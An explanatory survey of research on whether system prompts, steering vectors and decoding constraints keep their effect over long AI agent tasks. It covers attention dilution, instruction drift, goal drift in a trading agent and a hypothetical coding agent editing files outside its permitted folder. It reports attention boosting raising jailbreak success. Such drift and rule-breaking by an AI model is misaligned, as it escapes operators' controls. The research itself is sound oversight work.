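# Does inference-time steering of language models persist across long agent trajectories?

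## Steering at inference time, agents, and what it means for steering to persist

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, billions of numbers set during training that normally stay fixed while people use the model. Inference-time steering is any way of changing the model's behaviour while it runs without changing its weights. It has three main forms. A system prompt is text at the start of the model's input that sets its role, rules and goal. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to the model's internal state to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. A decoding constraint is a rule that removes or reweights candidate words just before the model outputs one.

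Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, classify ways of adapting a model by what they change. Fine-tuning (further training) changes the weights, prompting changes the input, and steering vectors change the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes between input and output. The researchers see it as an advantage that an operator can switch a vector on or off at any time without retraining, but they warn that activation steering is not guaranteed to be stable in the long term.

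Stability over time matters most for agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, where it chooses an action, calls a tool such as a file editor, reads the result and chooses again, sometimes hundreds of times on one task. Its trajectory is the full sequence of its reasoning, actions and observations. Researchers have mostly tested steering on single replies, so a method with good results may have been tested over only one step. Whether it still works at step 200 depends on how the model processes a long input, which is easiest to understand by starting with how the model produces a single token.

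### How a transformer produces one token

Modern language models are transformers, networks that take a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this passage as a residual stream: each token has one running vector, and every layer reads that vector and adds its own result to it. Information that one layer writes therefore stays available to all later layers, unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative. With h_ℓ for the stream after layer ℓ, the update in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) is

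h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

The feed-forward part works on each token separately. Attention is the only operation that makes one token depend on another, a point that *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) sets out in its background section. From each token's stream the layer computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query q of the newest token with the key k_j of every token so far and turns the comparisons into weights:

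a_j = exp(q·k_j / √d) / Σ_i exp(q·k_i / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in the query vector. The weights are positive and sum to one. The layer averages the values with these weights and adds the result, after one more multiplication, to the newest token's stream. A token with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing, even though it is still in the input.

After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary and rescales the scores into probabilities. The software then samples one token according to those probabilities or, under greedy decoding, takes the most likely one. It appends the token to the input and repeats the process.

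Language model software stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* that the cache takes up 136 kilobytes per token for Gemma 3-4B, a small Google model. The cache holds nothing that the residual stream does not already determine. The researchers generated 30 tokens with the cache and 30 without it, recomputing everything, on six models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters, and got the same tokens both ways.

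This matters for steering because an early token's entries do not change later. *Curved Inference* (2025) describes the vectors of earlier tokens as frozen once the model has processed them. So if software altered the stream while the model was processing a token, the change stays in that token's cached keys and values at all the layers above.

### Where the three controls enter

A model processes a system prompt as ordinary tokens and stores their keys and values at each layer. After that, the prompt can affect the output only through attention to those keys and values. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) measured this effect by running the same response through a model with and without a steering instruction in the prompt, then subtracting one set of activations from the other. In Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, an instruction to be sycophantic (to flatter and agree with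 the user) changed the activations strongly on some tokens of the response and barely on others.

The usual steering vector pushes equally on every token. At one chosen layer, software replaces each token's residual stream vector h with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α is the dose. To find v, researchers contrast two sets of activations. In Contrastive Activation Addition, the method of Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, the raw material is a set of multiple-choice questions, each of which appears twice. One copy ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, the other with the letter of the opposite answer. The researchers recorded the residual stream at that letter in both copies, subtracted, and averaged the differences over hundreds of questions. Whatever the two copies share cancels out.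 The average difference is v.

They then tested the vectors on 50 new questions per behaviour. Llama 2 13B Chat gave an average probability of 0.57 to corrigible answers, roughly those that showed a willingness to let people change the model. A dose of +1 raised this to 0.83 and a dose of −1 lowered it to 0.45. A system prompt alone raised it to 0.79, and the prompt and vector together raised it to 0.93. Sycophancy hardly changed, going from 0.63 to 0.60 under a positive dose. All these figures measure the choice of a single answer letter, so they don't test whether steering persists over a long trajectory.

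The subtraction removes only what the two sets have in common, so if the examples of a behaviour also happen to share a topic, the topic ends up in v. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately caused this in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* by drawing about 90% of their examples from one cluster of topics. A vector built from plain averages then pointed largely along the topic (a cosine similarity of 0.85, where 1 means the same direction) and lost 46% of its score on ten test concepts. The test used single replies, whereas an agent's software would add the same unwanted topic component to thousands of tokens in a row.

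Papers also measure steering strength, α, in different units. Xenos and colleagues scale α by the length of each token's own vector. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) scales its uniform vector by the average gap between the two sets of activations. The same α in two papers therefore need not mean equally strong steering. Herbster and colleagues also test conditional steering, which intervenes only on tokens whose activations fall on the wrong side of a threshold.

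A decoding constraint acts last, changing the next-token probabilities but not the residual stream. The software sets the probabilities of forbidden tokens to zero, rescales the rest and samples from them. A forbidden token therefore never appears, whether at step 1 or step 200. How much this improves safety depends on whether a rule about tokens can capture the behaviour the operator wants to prevent.

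### A coding agent at step 1 and at step 200

Suppose a coding agent has the rule "never edit files outside the folder payments", and a user asks it to repair a failing test. The software around the model, called the scaffold, runs the loop, formats the tool calls and manages the context, which is everything the model reads at a given step. This example follows the design of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, as described in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026).

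The scaffold first builds a list containing general instructions, tool definitions, a permissions message naming the folders the agent may write to, a description of the working directory and, at the end, the user's request. Messages have roles, which in descending priority are system, developer, user and assistant. (Codex gives the permissions message the developer role; "system prompt" is used loosely for all the opening instructions.) The model reads the list and produces either a tool call, such as a command that prints a file, or a closing message to the user. The scaffold executes any tool call, appends the call and its output to the list, and sends the list back to the model. According to Bolin, the agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control to the user.

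For the sake of illustration, let the opening instructions take 3,000 tokens, the request 200, and each step another 500.

| Part of the context | Step 1 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening instructions, tools, permissions | 3,000 tokens, 20 of which state the folder rule | The same 3,000 tokens |
| User's request | 200 tokens | The same 200 tokens |
| Reasoning, tool calls and tool output | None | About 99,500 tokens of file listings, source code, error messages and past edits |
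| Share of the context that states the rule | 0.6% | 0.02% |

At step 200, the text of the rule in the prompt is still the same. Codex keeps each old prompt as an exact prefix of the next one so that the server can reuse earlier computation. When permissions change in the middle of a task, the scaffold appends a new message and leaves the old one as it was. The rule's keys and values also stay the same, and only what follows the rule changes, at least until the context nears its limit and the scaffold replaces older material with a summary, a step called compaction.

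Software has to add a steering vector afresh to each token, and someone has to decide which tokens to steer. Panickssery and colleagues steered every position after the user's prompt. In an agent, much of what comes after the prompt is tool output, which the model reads but did not write. Herbster and colleagues allow for steering either all tokens or only the generated ones. If the server keeps the cache between turns, entries that the vector altered at step 5 are still in use at step 200. If the server recomputes the cache at every turn, as Pinto did in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), entries are altered only where the software applies the vector again. In either case, the text that the steered model wrote remains in the context.

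A decoding constraint for this agent could block every token that would take the path field of a file-editing tool outside the payments folder. But the shell tool in Codex accepts free-text commands, which can also write files. Codex therefore uses a sandbox to limit what those commands can do. The sandbox acts outside the model and is not a form of steering. Bolin adds that it covers only Codex's own shell tool, so tools from other suppliers must enforce their own limits.

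### Four meanings of persistence

An engineer who reports that the folder rule "persisted for 200 steps" could be making any of four claims.

The weakest sense of persistence is presence, meaning that the control still takes part in the computation. An engineer can check this for a prompt by finding the rule in the context, and for a vector by measuring how much of it reaches later layers. Pinto cites such a measurement for three model families. When the vector was applied at the same layer and strength in both settings, its strength at the last layer of a tool-using agent was between 0.83 and 1.16 times that in ordinary chat.

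Effect means that the agent behaves differently at a given step than it would have without the control. Coherence means that the output is still fluent, relevant and free of repetition, and a coding agent must also produce tool calls that the scaffold can parse. Compliance over the whole trajectory is the most demanding claim, because it requires that the agent edit nothing outside the folder from the first step to the last. Researchers can average effect and coherence over steps, but a single edit outside the folder makes the whole run non-compliant.

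A steering vector can lose much of its effect within a single reply, even while it is still being applied. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain everyday and technical subjects while they added a vector for an unrelated topic to every generated token. In 3.8% of 4,877 responses, the model broke off, wrote something like "wait, that's not right", and started again with a better answer. In one case, it drifted from a probability question into a discussion of body positions, scored 0 out of 100 for relevance, then corrected itself and scored 75 with the vector still active.

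Text in the prompt can lose its effect in the same way. *DIAL* (2026), which trains models to follow an instruction to an adjustable degree, includes a 10-turn test where a comparison model received the wanted concept as one line in the first turn. The line stayed in the conversation, but the model stopped expressing the concept from turn 2. By turn 10 the model's overall score was 0.12, no better than the 0.16 of an unsteered model.

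Steering can also keep its effect while the replies become less coherent. Xenos and colleagues held 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B on five concepts and had a judge model rate each reply separately for the concept and for fluency. With their own refined vector, the share of replies that expressed the concept rose from 95% to 98% over the conversation. The share that expressed it and were also fluent fell from 93% to 80%, a decline that scoring only the concept would have missed. With a system prompt instead, the replies stayed fluent, but the joint share fell from 91% to 71% as the concept faded. Herbster and colleagues found a pattern like the vector's in 40 ten-turn conversations with Llama-3.3-70B. Uniform steering restored compassion in a model instructed to be dismissive, but coherence declined over the turns.

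None of this implies that the agent will comply for a whole run. If the folder rule cuts stray edits to one per thousand steps, and steps are independent, about 18% of 200-step runs will still contain at least one. A run without stray edits also does not show that the rule had an effect. If the bug is in the payments folder, the agent has little reason to edit anything else, with or without the rule.

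Steering can also affect a model's behaviour after it is switched off. If an operator switches a vector off at step 100, the model continues from a hundred steps of steered text, so good behaviour at step 150 may be due more to that text than to the vector itself. McKenzie and colleagues give some idea of how strong this influence can be, estimating that the recent on-topic text explains roughly half of the quality of what the model writes after correcting itself.

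### What can distort a persistence experiment

Long contexts change a model's output even without steering. Herbster and colleagues counted how often a reply reused sentences or four-word sequences from earlier turns. Both counts rose over the conversation in the unsteered model too, partly because there was more earlier text to match. By comparing against this baseline, they showed that uniform steering added further repetition. McKenzie and colleagues found no restarts in 7,892 trials without a vector, so it is hard to dismiss the restarts under steering as the model's ordinary behaviour. Pinto also compares against random vectors of the same length, since almost any large enough vector will change behaviour somehow. Testing the folder rule requires at least runs on the same tasks with the rule deleted.

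Later steps may be harder. A coding agent tends to start by reading files, which cannot break a rule about editing. By step 150 it may have traced the failing test to a shared library in another folder, and the rule then blocks the fix for the first time. Violations would cluster late in the run even if the rule's influence had not weakened. *DIAL* controls for this by posing the same requests twice, once in a 10-turn conversation and once each on their own. The steered model scored 0.65 points lower over turns 2 to 10 than on the identical requests in isolation, so the gap came from the conversation and not from the difficulty of the requests. This is a large loss, since the steering benchmark used, AxBench, scores from 0 to 2. Xenos and colleagues instead give every method the same fixed sequence of follow-up questions. That makes the comparison between methods fair, but a decline within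 one method could still reflect the questions. The design in *DIAL* seems better suited to agents. An evaluation could present the situation at step 150 in a fresh, short context with the same rule, then compare the agent's behavior there with its behavior in the full run.

Most of these experiments also use a second language model as judge, which can score certain styles higher. This is a particular problem for measuring persistence because style drifts over a conversation. If replies grow longer or more formulaic, the score can change even when the behaviour does not. Xenos and colleagues had 23 people rate 296 single replies that their judge model had also rated. The people ranked the five methods in the same order, but the judge was stricter about fluency, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages. Herbster and colleagues check their judge against measures that don't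 require judgement, such as how probable the steered text is under the unsteered model. Such measures can also fail, and an audit of Pinto's own "length-controlled" metric found that it correlated with length. If an agent has a rule about folders, a list of changed files is enough to show whether it broke the rule, though assessing its coherence still requires some kind of judge.

The dose is the confound that researchers most easily overlook, because holding it constant looks like good experimental practice. Researchers often summarize how well steering carries over from chat to agents by dividing its effect in the agent by its effect in chat. Pinto examined this ratio using agents that alternate written reasoning with calls to dummy tools. Depending on the dose, the ratio ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.84 to 10.05 for one setting of Qwen2.5-7B. In all five settings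 that allowed the comparison, the same vector appeared stronger in agents than in chat at one dose and weaker at another.

Pinto addresses this by measuring the whole dose-response curve and finding the dose that gives half the full effect. This dose was slightly higher in the agent than in chat for Llama-3.1-8B (5.9 against 4.8) and much lower for Qwen2.5-7B (20.6 against 33.0). A dose that works well in chat could therefore be too weak for one agent and too strong for another.

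The curves also differ in shape. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports dose-response curves for five traits of a 35-billion-parameter agent. Autonomy and deference increased with the dose up to a threshold, where the output abruptly collapsed. Eagerness to use tools got worse at intermediate doses and settled into a different pattern at high ones. For persistence and risk calibration, no dose redirected the agent. Larger doses suppressed its habit of asking the user without producing a new behavior.

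*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that adding a fixed vector does not account for how much of the behaviour the model already shows. Over a 200-step trajectory the context changes, and the starting point h can change with it, so the same αv may be too small at one step and too large at another. If the effect of a single dose shrinks between step 1 and step 200, an experimenter cannot tell whether the vector has lost its power or the agent now needs a different dose. Distinguishing the two requires testing several doses at both steps.

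## Why a system prompt loses influence as the context grows

A system prompt can affect later tokens only through attention, whose weights always sum to one. If a model spread its attention evenly, a prompt of P tokens followed by t other tokens would receive a share of

P / (P + t)

If attention were spread evenly across tokens, a 1,000-token system prompt would get 10% of the weight in a 10,000-token context and 1% in a 100,000-token one. Its share falls because the added tokens also receive attention, an effect researchers call attention dilution.

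Real models do not spread attention evenly. A token's weight is proportional to the exponential of its score (q·k/√d, also called a logit), so a few tokens with high scores can outweigh thousands of others. Suppose each token in a 1,000-token prompt scores high enough to get 100 times the weight of an ordinary token. The prompt then gets about 50% of the total weight in a 100,000-token context, but only 9% in a million-token context. A fixed score advantage only delays dilution, and to keep a constant share, the prompt's advantage would have to grow with the logarithm of the context length.

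Standard attention does not guarantee such growth. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) proposes multiplying all scores by a factor that rises with the logarithm of the context length, and reports that models trained this way retrieve key information better from long contexts. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) shows that how fast the factor should rise depends on how many competing tokens score close to the highest one.

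*LongGuard* (2026) measured dilution in six guardrail models, which classify text as safe or unsafe. As the harmless text around an unsafe passage grew, up to a context of 32,000 tokens, attention shifted from the passage to the harmless text. When the researchers repeated the unsafe passage, its share of attention at 32,000 tokens was higher than it had been at about 250, so the proportion of unsafe text mattered more than the length of the context.

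### Why attention share is a poor measure of influence

A prompt's share of attention can overstate its influence because some tokens, called attention sinks, receive a large weight although they carry little information. The usual sink is the first token of the input. Each layer computes attention in several parallel units called heads, and according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token frequently receives the most attention in 98% of heads in Llama and other widely used models. *FocuSFT* (2026) reports an agent example in which, on a 4,096-token sample, a conventionally fine-tuned model gave only 13.5% of its attention to the content of the context, while the sink dominated the rest. Because the system prompt comes first, much of its measured share may be weight on a token that would attract attention whatever instructions the prompt contained.

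A token's contribution also depends on its value vector, which attention multiplies by the token's weight. *Contribution Weights* (2026) finds that the value vectors of sinks tend to point against those of meaningful tokens. A large weight on a sink can therefore suppress information rather than add it.

Averages over heads can mislead in the other direction, by obscuring a few heads that still attend closely to the prompt. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter coding model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, prompts that listed two to four small programming tasks. They found 122 heads whose output encoded the next task. When they masked the text of that task from about 93% of the heads in the upper two-thirds of the network, leaving only those 122 able to attend to it, the model still mostly wrote the right code. Masking the text from the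 122 alone also had little effect, but masking it from a wider set of 250 reduced performance sharply. So the average share of attention on an instruction could fall a long way without hurting performance much, provided these heads still attended to it.

The same experiments suggest that the instruction has to stay readable because the model keeps rereading it. A transformer has no separate memory for holding a goal, and passing information from one token to a later one uses up a layer, so Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model frequently compares the task text with the progress visible in the context to work out what remains. Halfway through a piece of code, they changed what the selected heads read from the task text, and the model switched to a different task. These were short coding exercises, so they do not show how reliably the heads find one line among 100,000 tokens.

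### Drift within eight rounds of dialogue

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea that dilution causes instruction drift, a fall in compliance with an unchanged instruction as the context grows. They gave each of two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French", and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. To test compliance at a given round, they replaced the partner's message with a fixed question and scored the answer with a short program, such as a language detector.

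Across 200 conversations, compliance with the system prompt fell significantly within eight rounds. The tested copy also began to follow its partner's system prompt, which it could infer only from the partner's messages. GPT-3.5 Turbo followed its own prompt better, but its compliance still dropped by 10%.

Li and colleagues then tracked the share of attention on the system prompt in one head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B, over 12 conversations. The share stayed almost constant while the model was writing a reply, but dropped sharply between turns. If the growing context were diluting attention evenly, the share would decline smoothly with every token, whoever wrote it. They prove that, in a simplified transformer without feed-forward layers, the vectors of text the model generates stay close to the narrow range of directions that the prompt's vectors occupy. Their explanation is that text from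 outside adds new directions, and attention moves towards them.

If this is right, tool output should weaken the system prompt's influence more than the agent's own reasoning does, because the agent did not write the tool output. This prediction extrapolates from dialogue, and the attention evidence is thin. It comes from one attention head and, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, shows only that drift and falling attention occur together. When they compared LLaMA2-7B before and after training on human feedback, the trained version gave more attention to the system prompt, but the prompt's share of attention still declined over the conversation.

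### How fast a prompt's trace fades

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measures the prompt's trace in the residual stream instead of relying on attention weights. The method takes two prompts, x and x′, appends the same continuation c to both, and subtracts the resulting vectors at layer l and token t of the continuation:

Δ_l(t) = h_l(x′ followed by c, t) − h_l(x followed by c, t)

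This difference is the prompt offset. The prompts must be followed by the same continuation, because otherwise a difference between the vectors could come from the different continuations rather than from the prompts.

Xiang used 400 pairs of prompts, each prompt about 30 tokens long. In some pairs a single word differed, and in others the second prompt was a paraphrase, a French translation or an unrelated sentence. Xiang continued each pair with eight Wikipedia passages and averaged over them to isolate the part of the offset that does not depend on the text that follows. The models were Pythia (160 million to 1 billion parameters), a family released with checkpoints from throughout training, and Qwen2.5 (0.5 and 1.5 billion).

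The size of the offset fell approximately as a power of t:

‖Δ_l(t)‖ ∝ t^(−α)

An exponent α of 1 would match even dilution. Trained models came close to this in the first layer, where α was mostly between 0.87 and 0.97. In deeper layers, α was about 0.55 to 0.7. Untrained networks had even lower exponents, roughly 0.2 to 0.5, so training makes the prompt's trace fade faster. Prompts that differed more produced a larger offset, but the offset faded at nearly the same rate. In layer 11 of trained Pythia-160m, α was 0.69 for a one-word change and 0.70 for two unrelated sentences.

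With α = 0.6, the offset would shrink by a factor of 100^0.6, or about 16, between 1,000 tokens and 100,000, which is roughly where the coding agent is at step 200. This estimate extrapolates far past the measured windows, which end between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, so small changes in the exponent matter. The factor would be 13 with an exponent of 0.55 and 25 with 0.7. In trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, the decay slowed between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, to an exponent as low as 0.23 in some layers. If that rate continued, the same hundredfold increase in tokens would shrink the offset only threefold. Xiang traces the slowdown in the first layer to attention that oscillates with distance, so it may be temporary.

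Part of the measured decline also comes from changes in the offset's direction. As t grows, the offset depends more on the particular text that follows, so averaging over passages cancels some of it. Before averaging, the offset's length falls a little more slowly, with exponents of 0.52 to 0.57 in the deeper layers of Pythia-160m.

### Direct reading, relay and the bound for long contexts

A prompt can influence a late token through a direct path, in which the token attends to the prompt, or a relay path, in which it attends to a continuation token that has already absorbed information from the prompt. Relay cannot happen in the first layer because the continuation tokens enter it identical in both runs.

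Xiang builds a theorem from these two paths. If scores cannot exceed some limit B in size, the prompt's share of attention is at most P·e^(2B)/(P + t), which is dilution with a fixed advantage. The offset at one layer is then at most the sum of three terms: a multiple of the offset at the same token one layer below, a multiple of the average offset over all earlier continuation tokens (the relay), and a direct term proportional to P/t. Applying this through all L layers gives

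‖Δ_L(t)‖ ≤ C · P · (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

where C depends on the network but not on t or P. Relay adds at most one logarithmic factor per layer after the first, and for very large t the division by t wins. For any given text so far, the model's next-token probabilities therefore eventually become almost the same whichever prompt came first.

The theorem's bound becomes informative only when t is much larger than P·e^S, where S is the gap between the highest and lowest scores that a token assigns. In the first three layers of trained Pythia-160m, the typical gap is 17 to 18, so e^S exceeds ten million. For a 30-token prompt, t would have to exceed hundreds of millions of tokens, and deeper layers have wider gaps. The theorem therefore neither predicts the measured exponents nor conflicts with them. It also does not cover models that scale their scores with context length, as Nakanishi proposes,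 or models in which each token attends only to a sliding window of recent text.

The measurements also help explain why training speeds up the decay. In untrained Pythia-160m, relay accounted for 73% to 97% of the late offset beyond the first layer and barely weakened with distance. Early in training, by about one billion tokens, relay had begun to lose information. Attention sinks appeared only later, so they did not start the process. In the fully trained model, the direct and relay parts partly cancel, and their separate exponents no longer explain the total. Attention weights were again a poor predictor of the decay, working only for a brief period early in training before sinks came to dominate them.

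To test whether dilution causes the decay, Xiang offset it by adding s·log((q + 1)/P) to the attention score of each prompt token after the first, where q is the position of the token attending to the prompt and s is the strength of the intervention. If attention is spread evenly, s = 1 exactly offsets the prompt's shrinking share. As a placebo, Xiang applied the same boost to an equally long stretch at the start of the continuation. Xiang used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to check for harm to the model's predictions.

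| Boost in trained Pythia-160m | α in layer 6 | α in layer 11 | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.65 | – |
| Prompt, s = 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 2.6% |
| Prompt, s = 1 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 16.1% |
| Placebo, s = 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 1.3% |
| Placebo, s = 1 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 10.3% |

The full boost removed most of the decay, which is good evidence that dilution drives it in this model. The placebo complicates the result because it produced about half of the effect in layer 6 and 30% of it in layer 11. Xiang's explanation is that relay has already passed a trace of the prompt to the first tokens after it. Using a separate boost for each head made the prompt's influence grow with distance, but it raised perplexity by at least 140%, so the network was no longer working normally.

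These results come from models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, without instruction tuning, reading text written by people. An agent mostly reads tool output and its own writing. A preliminary run with model-written continuations gave exponents within 0.1 of the others, which is reassuring about model-written text, but larger models with chat training could behave differently. A smaller offset also does not necessarily mean that an agent breaks more rules. Researchers have to measure that by counting violations in agents' actions.

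In *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026), Marklová, Milička and colleagues partly tested whether a prompt loses influence as the context grows, using five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, three of them instruction-tuned. They had each model write 100 tokens of a poem, then recomputed the probability of every token as if the prompt had asked for a rating of the poem instead. Changing the prompt altered the probabilities most at the beginning of the poem and less as it went on. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B, however, the effect stayed larger than that of merely rewording the request. Some influence may therefore remain, as in *Drift No More?* (2025), which models drift as levelling off, but 100 tokens are too few to tell.

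### How a prompt keeps acting through the text it has caused

A prompt may have its most lasting influence through the text the model has already written, and a fixed continuation rules this out. When a model writes freely, the prompt shapes the first tokens, which then shape the next ones. For example, a model told to write in French will start in French, and will then probably continue in French whether or not it still draws on the instruction.

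Xiang tested this by letting Qwen2.5-0.5B and Pythia-160m write freely from different prompts and training a simple classifier to identify the prompt from a short window of the text. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer detect differences in the prompts' detail, phrasing or genre. It could still identify the prompt's language, with an accuracy of 0.81 for Qwen and 0.84 for Pythia, where guessing would give 0.5. When different prompts were followed by the same text, the trace of the prompt's language faded about as fast as that of a single changed word, so the text each model generated probably preserved it. In each of the three scenes tested, however, between 4 and 11 of Qwen's 32 texts switched language.

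This probably favours some instructions over others. A rule about language or format is visible in every message the agent writes, whereas the folder rule leaves almost no evidence while the agent is reading files and editing inside the folder. At step 150, when the obvious fix lies in another folder, the context may hold 150 steps of compliant work that never mention the restriction, so the agent depends on attention to the original 20 tokens. If the agent restated the rule in its reasoning, it would have a more recent copy. The text can also carry the wrong instruction forward, as when the chatbots in the 2024 dialogues adopted their partners' prompts.

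### What extra attention to the prompt gains and costs

If dilution weakens the prompt, one remedy is to give it more attention. Li and colleagues propose split-softmax, which does this by adjusting the attention weights after the model computes them. It replaces the system prompt's total share of attention, π, with π^k, where k is between 0 and 1, and scales down all other weights so that the sum remains one. With k = 0.5, a share of 10% becomes 32% and a share of 1% becomes 10%, so the boost is proportionally larger when the prompt has faded more.

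They compared split-softmax with two alternatives in eight-round conversations with LLaMA2-chat-70B. One repeats the system prompt before user messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. All three improved compliance but lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. For the same loss on MMLU, split-softmax matched or beat the alternatives on average, but the methods differed in how well their effects lasted. Guidance worked very well in the first round and then faded. Split-softmax was stronger than repetition in early rounds and weaker in later ones. Repetition takes up context, but for a long task the later rounds matter more. *DIAL* also reports a benefit from repetition over ten turns. With the steering prompt in every user turn, the model's overall score at turn 10 was 1.34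 out of 2, whereas with the prompt given only once it ended close to the score of an unsteered model.

Xiang applied the logarithmic boost to instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with the system prompt "answer only in French". The share of 2,048-token samples entirely in French rose from 31% to 94% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model at s = 0.5, and from 84% to between 94% and 100% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. As a side effect, the share of the larger model's outputs that discussed the instruction in their second half rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%. The test forced a fixed length, and much of this discussion was filler after the story had ended.

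In eight-turn conversations with natural endings, the echo in late turns did not increase. The gains were also smaller, with 78% of conversations staying in French without a boost and 84% to 91% with one. With 32 conversations per condition, these differences could be due to chance. Within these lengths, extra attention helped, but increasing the boost with the context to match the rate of dilution had no clear advantage over a constant boost of the same average size.

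*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare et al., 2025) tested a constant boost more widely, on 15 tasks with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its method, InstABoost, adds the same amount to the attention scores of all instruction tokens in every head. Compared with the instruction alone, success rose from 0.69 to 0.88 on expressing an emotion and from 0.86 to 0.93 on adopting a persona, but did not improve on question answering or on avoiding toxic language. On jailbreaking tasks, where success means complying with harmful requests, it rose from 0 to 0.59. The method strengthens whatever text the operator marks, so its safety depends on that text.

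They also show that a model can attend too much to its instruction. SpotLight, an earlier method, guarantees the instruction a minimum share of attention. When the instruction was to sound sad and the minimum was 0.4, the model answered "How do you define art?" by describing its sadness and ignored the question. A coding agent in that state would repeat the folder rule and overlook the error message. All of these tests used single replies.

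The choice of attention heads can also matter. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) increases attention to marked text by editing that text's key vectors. The method uses directions learned from examples and edits only the heads that respond to relevance. On a pronoun-rewriting task, Qwen3-4B scored 93 with this method and 91 without steering. Applying random directions to all heads lowered the score to 37. The method added 0.03 seconds per input of about 4,400 tokens, whereas PASTA, which rewrites the attention weights, added one second and nearly doubled memory use.

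None of these experiments approaches the length of the coding agent's task, which would probably need larger boosts. If attention were spread evenly across tokens, an operator would have to multiply the weight of the folder rule's 20 tokens by about 32 to give the rule the same share at step 200 as at step 1. Guardieiro and colleagues tried multipliers only up to 20. Applying the multiplier of 32 to all 3,000 tokens of opening instructions would give them about half of all attention, leaving less for the code and error messages that the agent needs to read. Boosting only the rule would be better, but the operator would have to know in advance which sentence of the prompt will matter.

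## How well agents keep to their system prompt over long tasks

Researchers score agents' actions, such as the stocks they buy or the code they write, to find out whether a prompt's fading influence leads agents to disobey it. Many of these experiments measure goal drift, an agent's departure from its assigned goal over the course of a task.

### A stock trader pressed towards a second goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put a model in charge of a fictional investment firm's portfolio. The system prompt set one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. The stocks fell into two groups, so that pursuing one goal meant neglecting the other. Each step was one trading quarter, in which the agent read new prices, called its tools and bought or sold stocks. The agent also received emails and news articles containing arguments for the other goal,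 but no orders to switch to it.

The researchers scored drift from 0 to 1 by comparing the share of its budget that an agent put into goal-aligned stocks with and without this pressure. An agent that put in 80% without the pressure and 60% with it scored 0.2.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were tested over 30 steps, with 20 random seeds. When the prompt only stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. When the prompt also included an instruction to treat this as the only goal and ignore the other, drift nearly disappeared. Much of the drift under the first prompt may therefore have come from a vague instruction rather than a forgotten one.

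Agents had more trouble in a second experiment, which required them to switch goals. The prompt told them to pursue profit for a while so that they could cut emissions later, then return to the emissions goal. The profit phase lasted up to 64 steps, or over 90,000 tokens, and the researchers scored the 10 steps after it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though it sometimes kept a few from the profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 steps. Across models, drift came more from failing to sell old stocks than from buying the wrong new ones.

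The researchers ran two variations to test whether distance from the prompt caused the drift, as attention dilution would suggest. First, they replaced the whole profit phase with one equally long message that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower in almost every case. Then they restored the user's messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings, and drift increased with the number of such replies. An agent that copied these replies would write nonsense instead of trading, and so get the maximum drift score.

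The agent's record of past behaviour seems to matter more than the number of tokens since the prompt. Arike and colleagues call this evidence suggestive because most of the correlations with the original drift scores were not statistically significant. A single repeated token may also be unusually easy for a model to ignore.

### Newer models resist pressure but can inherit drift

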